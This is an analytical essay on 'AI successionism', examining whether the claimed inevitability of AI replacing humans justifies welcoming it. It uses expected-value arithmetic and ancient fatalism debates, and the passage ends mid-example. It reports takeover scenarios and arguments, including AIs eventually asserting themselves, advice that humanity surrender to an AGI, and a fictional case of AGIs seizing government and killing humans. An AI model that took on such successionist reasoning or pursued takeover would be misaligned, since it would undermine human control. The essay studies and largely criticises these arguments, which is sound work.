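# Self-fulfilling inevitability and defeatism in arguments for welcoming AI successors

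## What AI succession means and who says it should be welcomed

AI succession is the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings who steer the future. AI systems would make the large decisions that humans make now, such as who governs, what the economy produces and which research goes ahead. Humans might live on comfortably, live on badly or die out. Successionism is the view that such a change would be acceptable or good, and that people should welcome it.

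Engineers and computer scientists have published versions of the idea since at least the 1980s. Some argue on moral grounds that machines would deserve to succeed humans, while others predict that they will do so anyway. Most combine the two arguments to some degree, which is one reason the debate is muddled.

"Succession" can mean two different losses. Humans could lose control, or they could disappear as the beings whose lives matter. Critics have named the views that welcome each. Control successionism is the view that human judgement should no longer direct the future. Mild versions would let incorruptible software run some government offices, while strong versions would let AI systems direct society and people's own lives according to the systems' own judgement. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or other organic life, could still be good,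 perhaps better than ours.

A person can hold the first view and find the second appalling. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, proposes handing decisions to "philosophically reflective" AIs, on the grounds that they would more often get important moral questions right and less often commit moral catastrophes. That proposal doesn't require humans to die out. The two views also depend on different facts. Experiential successionism makes sense only if AIs can have experiences worth having, but an AI could end up in charge without having any experiences.

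The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that journalists use the term "AI successionism" too narrowly. Torres says they apply it to people who want autonomous machines, built from scratch, to displace us. Many others in the industry reject that goal and want the successors to be transformed humans, people who have merged with machines or copied their minds into software. Torres cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that merging is the only way "we" will survive superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Torres expects ordinary humans to die out on that path too, since they would be useless to the new beings and in their way, and so calls both camps "pro-extinctionist".

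Torres is right that the line is blurry, and the best-known successionists blur it too, as the quotations below show. But the claim that humans would soon vanish from a world of enhanced posthumans is a forecast, and people who hope for coexistence don't share it. The narrower word is still useful because it names the people who welcome AI systems being in charge.

There don't seem to be many successionists. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, estimates that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, roughly 8.3 billion do not want AI to take over, though this figure is rhetorical and doesn't come from a survey. Successionists still get a hearing because of who they are, and they include one of the most honoured researchers in AI.

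### Moravec, Sutton and Musk

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out an early version of this view at book length in *Mind Children* (1988). He observes that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that libraries and computers already hold much of that culture. He argues that culture still needs people to carry it on, but will stop needing them once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. At that point, he writes, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but insists in the same passage that this is "not oblivion".

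Moravec held this view partly because the machines would continue human culture, and partly because he expected people to move into machines themselves. Brad Leithauser describes the procedure in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), his review of the book for *The New Yorker*. A robot surgeon simulates the brain one layer at a time, lets the conscious patient switch between the simulation and the original, and cuts away each layer of tissue once the patient is satisfied, until the skull is empty. The review's title comes from a remark Moravec made about himself. Leithauser enjoyed the book but thought it skimped on the darker psychological and moral side, and he noticed that its arguments proceed "with a sureness that verges on the inexorable".

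Moravec's recommendations were more cautious than his reputation suggests. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) predicted robots with the general competence of humans between 2030 and 2040, and said humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on your point of view. Daniel Faggella, one of the newer advocates along with Matthew Barnett, has since built a programme around the phrase "worthy successor". Moravec also described at length how people would stay safe and fed. Taxes on robot industries would pay everyone a pension, and the retirement age would gradually fall towards birth, giving the human race a "long, comfortable retirement". Only humans would ever have the vote. Automated companies would have the law built into their software, and would band together against any company that went rogue.

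For the middle of this century, at least, Moravec was telling voters to defend their position, and he thought they had the means, though one can doubt that his scheme would hold. A 1995 *Wired* profile, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, summed up his mood in its headline, which said that the robots will displace us but Moravec isn't worried because they "Will Love Us".

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta goes further. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a Toronto conference in 2023, called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Sutton said humans are not the final form of intelligent life and should celebrate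 their successors instead of resisting them. But he said everyday systems such as self-driving cars do not need to be set free.

That July, Sutton gave a talk in Shanghai titled "AI Succession". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described it in issue 340 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2023). According to Clark, Sutton expects humans to build machines that will surpass them and take over as the main force driving progress in the world, and thinks our species can have a "comfortable retirement", Moravec's phrase, if people manage the transition carefully. Clark's own reading is that Sutton belongs to the school that thinks AI is inevitable, "so we might as well just get along with it".

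Sutton has since said much the same in his own voice. In *Richard Sutton*, the transcript of a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he calls succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable. He gives a four-step argument that begins with the absence of any world government and ends with the tendency of the most intelligent beings to gain power. He also encourages people to "think positively" about succession. He says that understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science, and that from the point of view of the universe, the arrival of designed minds would rank with the formation of stars and the origin of life. In his view, it is "our choice" whether to take pride in AIs as our offspring or look on them with horror.

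So on Sutton's account, we can't control whether succession happens, but we can choose our attitude toward it. He allows that it could turn out badly, and he would like any change to be voluntary. But he thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and advises people to tend to their own families and local goals.

Patel accepts all four steps but doesn't draw Sutton's conclusion. He points out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should have asked which kind of change was coming. He wants people to give AI systems sound values, much as parents try to do with children whose lives they can't plan. Someone can therefore believe that succession is certain and still think that nearly everything important about it remains open.

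Sutton's most recent statement, the abstract of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, links the forecast to the attitude. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests viewing AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. This could mean that AI deserves a welcome because it is a big step, or because it is an inevitable one, and the second reading is the problematic one. In the same abstract, he opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety", so his advice concerns public policy as well as private feelings. At another Shanghai event, in September 2025, he had said that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

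Elon Musk's position is less clear. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he used the image again, this time without dread, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying, and Torres collects several similar reactions. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says the remark recasts his old warning, and adds that Musk continues to speak of AI's risks.

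Taken literally, the post is a conditional claim about what success would look like if humanity is a bootloader, and it implies nothing about whether humans would still be around afterwards. Musk gave a fuller account in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast two weeks later. In the extracts translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he grants that AI might still threaten human survival. He says that no individual can call off the global race, which left him to either watch or take part, and that he took part because a participant may have some influence over where the technology goes. He doubts that humans can keep control of machines far more intelligent than they are. Musk is resigned to the race but plans to influence its result, and advising people to join it because they can't stop it is not quite the same as advising them to welcome it for that reason.

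### Three reasons for the welcome

The simplest reason for welcoming AI successors is that they would be better than us, whether wiser, happier, more capable, or more moral. Sigal Samuel's definition of successionists for Vox, which Torres quotes, centres on their belief that AIs "could become our moral superiors". This value argument does not depend on inevitability. If AI successors would make a far better world, that would be a reason to build them even if stopping were easy, and anyone who disagrees has to argue about what makes a world good.

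A second reason is kinship. Moravec writes of "progeny" and Sutton of "offspring", and parents don't normally resist being outlived by their children. But kinship guarantees very little about what the heirs will be like. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would calmly hand power to a coming generation of Nazis. Sutton also remarked that we choose whether to count AIs as family, which weakens the argument because people then need some further reason to choose that way.

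The prudential argument, which is the subject of this report, is that succession can't be stopped, so welcoming it serves us better than a fight we are bound to lose. It can persuade people who are unmoved by the other two arguments, because it doesn't require agreement about values. Someone who thinks that AI successors would be much worse than humans, and unrelated to us, might still accept it. It also depends on a forecast in a way that the others do not. Showing that succession is avoidable would undermine it without affecting the value argument.

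In practice the reasons influence one another. Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people want to be on the winning side, and that this creates pressure to embrace "what seems inevitable". If he is right, some people praise the successors' virtues because they already believed succession was inevitable. This is a conjecture about motives, and it doesn't settle whether succession is in fact inevitable.

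### What welcoming would replace

Resisting succession could mean restraint or alignment work. Restraint covers the pauses, regulations, treaties and company decisions that slow, limit or prevent the building of AI able to displace humans. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues that humankind should not build machines of human-level ability or beyond unless someone can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. He admits that the power such machines promise, and the logic of arms races, will make this hard. Alignment work is research meant to make AI systems act as people intend and keep them under human direction. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the aim as finding a problem to give the machine whose solution we are sure to be happy with, however well the machine solves it. He says a fixed goal won't do and compares it to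 King Midas's wish. In his example, an AI told to prevent climate change might do so by eliminating the people who cause it.

Both sorts of effort need people to fund them, staff them, vote for them and accept their downsides. Critics of the prudential argument say it weakens this support, because few people will make sacrifices to prevent what they believe is certain. If enough people give up, succession may happen because they gave up, and the forecast will then seem to have been right all along.

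## The prudential argument, premise by premise

Sutton's forecast of succession and his advice not to resist it are the beginning and the end of the prudential argument. He gives the advice even though the machines may "displace us from existence", in words that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes. Something has to connect the forecast to the advice. Filled in with claims that Sutton and others make elsewhere, the argument runs like this:

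1. Succession will happen whatever people do.
2. Resistance can therefore only delay it or add costs.
3. Succession after failed resistance would be worse for us than succession we had welcomed.
4. We should choose the better of the outcomes open to us.

So we should welcome succession.

Step 1 is the inevitability premise. Someone who accepts all four steps has a decent reason to stop resisting, so a critic has to say which step is wrong.

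### Forecasts and judgements

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning and sorts their disagreements into those about forecasts and those about evaluations. The speakers' disagreement over whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor involves both. The prudential argument also combines forecasts with evaluations, so it helps to know which of its steps evidence could settle.

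Step 1 is purely a forecast. Sutton gave Patel four claims to support it: there is no world government, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and power will go to the most intelligent. Each claim could turn out true or false, and none is about whether the result would be good.

Step 2 does not simply follow from step 1, because the word "only" carries a judgement about the value of delay. Medicine only delays death, and people spend a great deal on it. If succession were certain to come in either 2040 or 2090, the extra fifty years would matter enormously to the people who lived through them, and might also leave time to build better successors. So step 2 counts against resistance only if the drawbacks of delay outweigh its benefits. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil leave little room for this comparison when they write,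 in a passage Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, that our only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it.

Step 3 combines a factual question about how AI systems would treat people who had tried to stop them with a judgement about whether the result would be "worse for us". That judgement depends on whether "us" means people alive today or every generation to come.

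An argument by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025), supports step 3. He says that thinkers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do almost any mental work people can) might come to see us as a threat and try to eliminate us. He describes a situation in which humanity and an AGI are each vulnerable to the other, which could lead to all-out war. He therefore thinks the search for ways to control an AGI could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

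According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026), Totschnig models the relationship between humanity and an AGI as an assurance problem, in which each party will cooperate if it expects the other to, and otherwise will not. Totschnig argues that humanity's best option is to surrender first, as long as the chance that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

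To illustrate where such a threshold comes from, suppose surrender is worth 100 to humanity if the AGI is cooperative and 0 if it isn't, while fighting is worth 40 either way. Surrender then has the higher expected value if the chance of a cooperative AGI is above 40 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) share Totschnig's fear of such a war. They argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that present law will probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do, which falls far short of handing over the future. Sutton gave a looser version of the same warning in Toronto. According to Rifat, he cautioned that AIs kept in an inferior status might eventually assert their place as our successors.

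One objection to step 3, from Mossakowski and Grass, is that Totschnig's model allows only attack or surrender. Another is that human goodwill may not secure peace. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), peace is stable only if the AGI itself would lose by fighting. The arguments for step 3 also mostly concern conflict with an AI that already exists. It is much less clear why a treaty that kept such an AI from being built for twenty years would make its eventual arrival worse.

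If step 3 is true, though, the remaining judgement is step 4, and most people would accept something like it. But it requires people to judge their conduct by its results alone, and some won't. Kulveit argues that succession lacks basic legitimacy, because most humans want their children to inherit the future and the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery. Someone who agrees with him may think it wrong to help, even if succession will happen anyway. Similarly, not everyone accepts the arms dealer's excuse that someone else would make the sale.

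### From "will" to "should"

Without steps 3 and 4, the argument is only a forecast, and advocates sometimes go directly from the forecast to welcoming AI successors. According to the Shanghai government, Sutton presented his four claims in Shanghai in September 2025 as the tenets of realistic prediction about AI, and gave his usual advice to embrace it with pride. But someone could accept all four claims and still dread the result.

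Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, did more or less that in October 2023, for example. He told an audience in Toronto that he guessed AIs "will take over" and that humanity was probably a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* quotes him as adding, "That's my best guess and I hope I'm wrong."

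In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung predicts that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One of his premises, very close to Sutton's thinking, is that if people can build AI capable of disempowering humanity, incentives and coordination problems will lead them to do so. But he uses the argument to support warnings about extreme risk.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the mechanism in more detail. Companies find that AIs are cheaper and more reliable than employees, so they check the AIs' work less and less, and eventually give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back lose out to those that don't. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish AIs with no motive to cooperate with humans. He therefore recommends countering it through the design of AIs' motivations,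 constraints on what they can do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

Sutton and Hendrycks both think that competition and superior intelligence tend to move power towards machines. But Hendrycks thinks the likely successors would be bad for us and that people might still stop them. Hinton expects the takeover and doesn't like it. Those two attitudes are consistent, so a forecast of succession isn't enough to justify welcoming it.

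People who want to get from "will" to "should" therefore need another premise, and a common one is that history or evolution is heading toward something good. According to Truthdig, Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Kulveit responds that every genocidal ideology has claimed to understand the arc of history, but that is guilt by association. A simpler objection is that many things that are certain to happen are bad, including the day when the ageing Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Even if digital life is the natural next step, Page needs a separate reason to call it desirable.

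Another addition is that it does no good to be miserable about what we can't change. This is sensible advice about feelings, but it is a reason to be calm rather than proud, and it applies equally to terrible and wonderful outcomes.

The prudential argument is better than either of these because it supplies a proper link, in steps 3 and 4. But it supports less than the word "welcome" suggests, and Totschnig's own word is "surrender". A town may open its gates to a besieging army because a long siege would end worse, and this may be wise even though the townspeople are not pleased. At most, the four steps recommend whatever behaviour gets us the better treatment. If quiet compliance would get the same treatment as enthusiasm, the argument gives no reason to be enthusiastic. The pride that Sutton asks for needs another basis, such as a belief that the successors are our children or would be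 better than us.

### How much rests on step 1

Arithmetic shows what happens to the argument when succession is likely but not certain. Let p be the chance of succession if people mostly welcome it, and q the chance if they mostly resist. Let H be the value of a future with no succession, W the value of succession that people welcomed, and R the value of succession after resistance has failed. Finally, let c be what people lose by resisting, whether or not it works. This would include the useful products they go without and the effort of enforcing the rules.

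If people welcome succession, they get W with probability p and H the rest of the time, so the expected value is:

pW + (1 − p)H

If they resist, they get R with probability q and H the rest of the time, and they pay the cost:

qR + (1 − q)H − c

Resisting is better when the second amount is larger than the first. Cancelling the H that appears on both sides and collecting terms gives:

(p − q)H > pW − qR + c

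Since pW is the same as (p − q)W + qW, this becomes:

**(p − q)(H − W) > q(W − R) + c**

The left-hand side is the expected gain from resisting, which is the reduction in the chance of succession, p − q, times how much better it would be to avoid succession than to welcome it. The right-hand side is the expected loss, which is the chance that resistance fails times the extra harm of having resisted, plus the burden of the effort.

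Solving the condition for q makes examples easier to work out. Resistance is worthwhile when q is below [p(H − W) − c] ÷ (H − R).

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. The scale is arbitrary, with 0 for a dead world and 100 for a good human future. The formula holds p and q fixed, although both may depend on what people believe.

Someone who thinks AI successors would be decent but not as good as a human future might set H at 100, W at 60, R at 40 and c at 2. Suppose she also puts p, the probability of succession if people welcome it, at 0.95. Then p(H − W) − c is 38 − 2, or 36, and H − R is 60, so resistance is the better choice if it can bring q below 36/60, or 0.60.

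That is a demanding test, because resistance would have to lower the chance of succession by 35 percentage points. If she thinks the best possible treaty would only lower it to 80 per cent, resisting is worth 50 and welcoming is worth 62, so she should welcome the successors. The prudential argument can therefore still hold if there is some doubt about step 1. An advocate only has to show that resistance would make too little difference, not that succession is certain.

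Someone else might agree with her about p but have a lower opinion of the successors, with W at 20 and R at 10. The top of the fraction is then 76 − 2 = 74 and the bottom is 90, so resisting is better if q is below about 0.82, a cut of only 13 points. The treaty that lowers q to 0.80 is now just worth having, since resisting has an expected value of 26 and welcoming 24. The two people agree about how likely succession is and how much a treaty would reduce that likelihood, but they should make opposite choices.

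The third case is true inevitability, where p and q are both 1. With the first person's values, welcoming is worth 60 and resisting is worth 40 − 2 = 38, which is 22 less. The left-hand side of the condition is zero because resistance doesn't change the chance of succession. The value of a human future, H, therefore doesn't affect the comparison, even if it is a million. This explains much of the argument's appeal, since an advocate who has established step 1 never has to discuss how good a human future might have been.

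Even then, resistance would be the better choice if it caused a delay valuable enough to raise R above 62. But R would then be higher than W, and step 3 would be false.

The values assigned to the two kinds of succession also matter. This table changes only those values, keeping p at 0.95, H at 100 and c at 2.

| What the person believes | W | R | Resistance pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
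| The successors are decent, and failed resistance makes things worse | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| The successors are poor, and failed resistance makes things a little worse | 20 | 10 | 0.82 |
| The successors are decent, and don't mind that people resisted | 60 | 60 | 0.90 |
| Humanity and everything else of value is lost either way | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| The successors are decent, but failed resistance leads to something worse than a dead world | 60 | −100 | 0.18 |

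The last row is the most favourable to the prudential argument. Someone who expects a failed fight to be as terrible as this row assumes should welcome succession unless resistance is very likely to work. People reason in roughly this way when they surrender to a much stronger army, and the reasoning isn't silly.

The row with zeros is the most favourable to resistance, which is worthwhile there if it cuts the chance of succession by just over two points. One story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ends with that result. Two AGI systems announce that they are the new government, and a large minority of humans accept them, hoping to ally with a rising power. A world war follows between this minority and the other humans, and the side with the AGIs' help wins. The survivors live pleasantly for a while. Once the economy no longer needs people, the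 AGIs harvest the planet's living matter, including humans, as material and fuel for new machines. The people who welcomed the AGIs die, as did those who fought them. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how probable this outcome is, but it shows why one can't assume that AGIs will reward people for welcoming them.

A person's estimate of W also depends on what kind of succession she imagines. For many people, W would be close to H under the mild control successionism that *Alignment and succession* calls entirely reasonable, and far lower if no humans were left. An advocate who argues that W is high by citing the mild version, and that p is high by citing the general trend of technology, may be talking about two different events.

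Calling succession "inevitable" tends to conflate two claims. The first is that succession is certain on the present course, which sets p at 1 but leaves q open. With the first person's values, resistance would then be worthwhile if it could bring q below about 0.63. The second is that resistance makes no difference, so p and q are equal. Only the second claim is enough to show that resistance is not worthwhile, and it does so even when succession is far from certain. If the chance of succession is 50 per cent either way, resisting still loses by 12 points.

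So evidence that AI is improving quickly, or that companies want to build successors, mostly supports a high p. The prudential argument needs evidence about q, which concerns what would happen if people seriously tried to stop succession. Of Sutton's four claims, his claim that there is no unified authority bears most directly on q.

He also told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. That is fair for one citizen acting alone, for whom p and q are practically equal. But the argument is about what "we" should do, so it depends on what millions of people and their governments could do together.

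### When the successors are at least as good as we are

All these cases assume that a future without succession would be better than one with it. If W is instead equal to H or higher, the left-hand side of the condition is at most zero, because resistance presumably doesn't make succession more likely and p − q is therefore zero or more. The right-hand side is at least zero, because W is higher than R (step 3) and resisting has a cost. Resistance is therefore never the better choice, whatever the chances of succession.

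Suppose W is 110, H is still 100, and a treaty is certain to prevent a succession that would otherwise be certain to happen. Resisting gives 98, which is 100 minus the 2 lost by resisting, and welcoming gives 110. The advice is still to welcome succession, even though it is completely avoidable. The advice therefore no longer depends on inevitability, and the prudential argument has become the value argument.

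The philosopher Derek Shiller argues this way, as Truthdig reports. He holds that if we could create artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. Advocates can reach a similar result by lowering H. When Patel raised the danger of handing power to beings we don't understand, Sutton replied that he is open to change because he thinks the world today is "pretty bad". *Why They Disagree* records five speakers who argue that AI is more likely to save humanity from self-destruction, for instance by war or engineered disease, than to cause it. If they are right, a future without advanced AI is worth less than it looks. But their argument lowers H only if people can't have AI's protection while staying in charge.

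An advocate who claims that W is higher than H also has to calculate W as an average over all the successors we might actually get without prevention, including those nobody would have chosen. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen and even be desirable, and then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen without prevention are good.

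Many advocates use both arguments at once. In Truthdig's summary of Page's view, the advance of cosmic evolution cannot be stopped and must not be. If nobody can stop it, there is little point in forbidding people to try. To find out which argument an advocate relies on, we can ask whether she would still welcome AI successors if a treaty could reliably prevent them. If she would, she is relying on the value argument. If not, her case depends on the claim that nothing people do would prevent succession, and she needs evidence for it.

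## What "inevitable" can mean, and when it makes effort pointless

Someone who calls AI succession inevitable could be making any of five claims:

1. Logic or physics already fixes that it will happen.
2. It will happen whatever we do.
3. It is very probable.
4. It will happen because of what people will predictably choose.
5. It will happen some day, in some form.

Only the inevitability premise, the claim that succession will happen whatever we do, makes resistance pointless outright. The other four claims are easier to defend, so people may be tempted to defend one of them and then argue as if they had established the inevitability premise.

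### Five claims under one word

The next solar eclipse will happen whatever anyone does, because human actions don't affect it, so a campaign to stop it would be pointless. AI succession would be comparable if a system already controlled the armies and power stations and had copied itself onto more computers than anyone could find, because banning it would then change nothing. No AI system is in that position today, so anyone who says succession will happen whatever we do must mean that no future law, treaty or discovery could prevent it, including the many that nobody has tried.

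The claim that logic makes the future inevitable is much weaker than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* gives the example of someone saying in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National. Red Rum did win, so the speaker was already right in 1972, but nobody would conclude that the other horses never had a chance. Similarly, if it is true today that AI systems will govern the world in 2100, then they will. But the same goes for everything that will ever happen, including what people bring about through years of hard work. And if people prevent succession, the prediction will have been false all along.

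Physics might fix the future in a more substantial way. Determinism is the view that everything has a cause and that any given set of causes can have only one effect, so the present state of the world settles everything that follows. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever one does. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people use "fatalism" for both. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, notes that the word sometimes means accepting determinism and sometimes means the view that events will turn out as they will "whatever we think or do".

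If determinism is true, the state of the world this morning settles whether a student will pass an exam next month, but partly by settling whether she revises. If she passes, it may well be because she revised. Likewise, if the world's present state settles who will be in charge in 2100, it also settles which treaties governments will sign before then, and one of those treaties may be what keeps humans in charge. So determinism is no reason for the student to stop revising or for governments to stop negotiating.

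"Inevitable" can also mean very probable. A person who can't swim and falls off a boat in mid-ocean will very probably drown, which is why people on boats wear life jackets. Geoffrey Hinton's guess that AIs will take over is a judgement of this kind. A high probability counts against resistance only if it stays high when people resist, and we can't tell from the number alone whether it does.

Some predictions depend on what people will choose. For example, someone might predict that the office fridge will be filthy by Friday because nobody is going to clean it, but anyone who minds can still clean it. Dung's premise about incentives and coordination problems is the same sort of prediction, about companies and governments. It doesn't make resistance pointless, because resistance would change the choices that the prediction depends on. Resistance is harder here than in the fridge example, though,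 because one company can't end a race on its own.

The claim that succession will come some day is probably the easiest to believe and the least useful. People repair their roofs even though every house eventually falls down. Sutton's claim that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works has no date, so no amount of waiting could refute it. The form of succession is also left open. An AI that ran the courts in the year 3000, under a constitution humans had written, might count as some degree of succession, and so would one that killed everybody in 2035. A person could be sure that something in this range will happen and still have good reason to try to prevent the worst and earliest versions.

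### The doctor and the dog

Greek philosophers argued about fate and effort more than two thousand years ago, and part of the dispute survives in Cicero's *De Fato*, a Latin dialogue that H. Rackham translated in 1942. Cicero sets it in the period after Julius Caesar's death. He and Hirtius, who was about to become consul, had been meeting to look for a policy that might keep the peace, and they turned to philosophy when they had finished the day's politics. The dialogue includes an argument that would have made their meetings pointless:

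1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the idle argument because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing. Cicero points out that it can be made without the word "fate". One can say instead that it has always been true, or always been false, that you will recover, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

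Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, especially needed to answer it because he believed that fate governs everything. He replied that some outcomes, the simple ones, come about whatever a person does, while others are fated together with the actions that produce them. If Oedipus is fated to be born to Laius, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be silly to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, Chrysippus said, "calling in a doctor is just as much fated as recovering".

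This makes step 1 false for any patient the doctor saves. The patient's recovery was fated, but so, in a sense, was the phone call that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* adds that even if earlier causes settle that a patient will recover, it can still be true that he would die without treatment. Fatalists, unlike determinists, have to deny this.

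The reply's comparison between calling a doctor and having a wrestling opponent is imperfect, because many patients recover without a doctor, while nobody can wrestle alone. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, concludes that Chrysippus must have meant all the causes that a particular outcome needs in the circumstances, including those that other patients could do without. She finds support in Bobzien's *Determinism and Freedom in Stoic Philosophy* (1998). On this reading, Chrysippus doesn't claim that doctors always help. Whether calling one is pointless depends on what brings about recovery from that illness, and you can't learn this from knowing that the result is fated.

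Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, objects that the precise time of Socrates' death depends on what he does, and refers readers to Bobzien on how Cicero may have mixed up his examples. Socrates is mortal, so he will die eventually, whatever he does, but that doesn't fix the day. Forecasters of succession can easily make the same mistake. Even if AI systems were certain to take over eventually, it wouldn't follow that they would do so by 2050 whatever we did.

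Ancient writers also credited Chrysippus, and Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, with an image very close to the prudential argument. A dog tied behind a cart can trot along willingly or be dragged, and it ends up in the same place. The Stanford entry doubts that Chrysippus meant this as advice to welcome whatever is coming, because he insisted that there was a point in deliberating, and there would be none if outcomes came regardless of our decisions. The image also fits AI succession badly, because the dog doesn't help move the cart, whereas people design AI systems, pay for them and decide where to use them.

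Carneades, a sceptic of Plato's Academy, wasn't satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power, including whether we call the doctor. Philosophers still disagree about this, but his argument doesn't help someone who wants us to welcome AI successors. If determinism takes away our power to resist them, it also takes away our power to welcome them, and advice to do either is useless.

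Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later follower of Aristotle, tried a more practical approach, which Hildebrandt thinks is his best argument against the Stoics. He argued that if we can't tell whether fate governs everything, it is safer not to believe that it does. People who wrongly believe in fate may neglect things they should have done, while people who wrongly reject it lose nothing, because they will do what they were always going to do.

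This argument applies only partly to AI, because the mistake that Alexander thought harmless could do harm. If the prudential argument is right that failed resistance makes succession worse, people who wrongly think they can prevent succession will make it worse by trying. The harms of both mistakes then have to be weighed. Alexander's worry about the other mistake still applies, because people who believe a false inevitability premise may fail to prevent a succession that they could have prevented.

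### The bomb with your number on it

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, describes a wartime version of the idle argument, which he says was very popular in London during the bombing. The siren sounds and a man sets off for the air-raid shelter. A fatalist tells him not to bother:

1. Either you are going to be killed in this raid or you are not.
2. If you are, you will be killed whatever precautions you take.
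3. If you are not, you will survive whatever precautions you neglect.
4. So your precautions will be either useless or needless.
5. So there is no point in taking any.

People applied the same reasoning to individual bombs. They thought a bomb was either destined to kill them or it wasn't, so taking shelter was pointless either way.

Dummett grants the fatalist step 1. Even if statements about the future are not yet true or false, as some philosophers hold, the fatalist could start from the claim that "you will be killed" will become one or the other. Dummett also accepts steps 2 and 3, provided that "if" is read so weakly that "you will survive even if you stay at home" follows from the mere fact that you will survive. Half of step 4 is also right, since any precautions taken by a man who is going to be killed will be in vain.

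The fatalist's mistake is to claim that the survivor's precautions were needless. Suppose the man goes to the shelter, a bomb flattens his house, and he lives. He was never going to be killed in this raid, so in the undemanding sense of "if", it is true that he survives even if he stays at home. But it is also true that if he stays at home, he is killed. Dummett points out that, in this sense of "if", both sentences can be true as long as the man goes to the shelter. Precautions are effective when a person survives if he takes them and dies if he doesn't. The fatalist's sentence can be true even when the precautions are effective, so it can't show that the shelter was needless.

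The fatalist might insist on a stronger meaning of "if", so that step 3 says what would really have happened had the man stayed in his chair. If step 3 were true in that sense, the shelter would be needless, but step 3 is false for this man, because he would have died under the rubble. Dummett prefers not to rely on the stronger meaning, which he says is notoriously hard to explain. The fatalist's argument fails on the weaker meaning too, because step 3 is then true but doesn't show that the shelter is needless.

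The philosopher Justin Bledin adds probabilities to the same story in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, where the choice is between going to the shelter and finishing supper. The fatalist says that if you are going to be killed, you are better off finishing supper, and that if you are going to survive, you are also better off finishing it. Bledin grants both claims. He then supposes that a large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely, that the large bomb would kill you anywhere, and that the small bomb would kill you unless you were in the shelter. He values life at 100 and death at −100, and subtracts 1 for the walk to the shelter.

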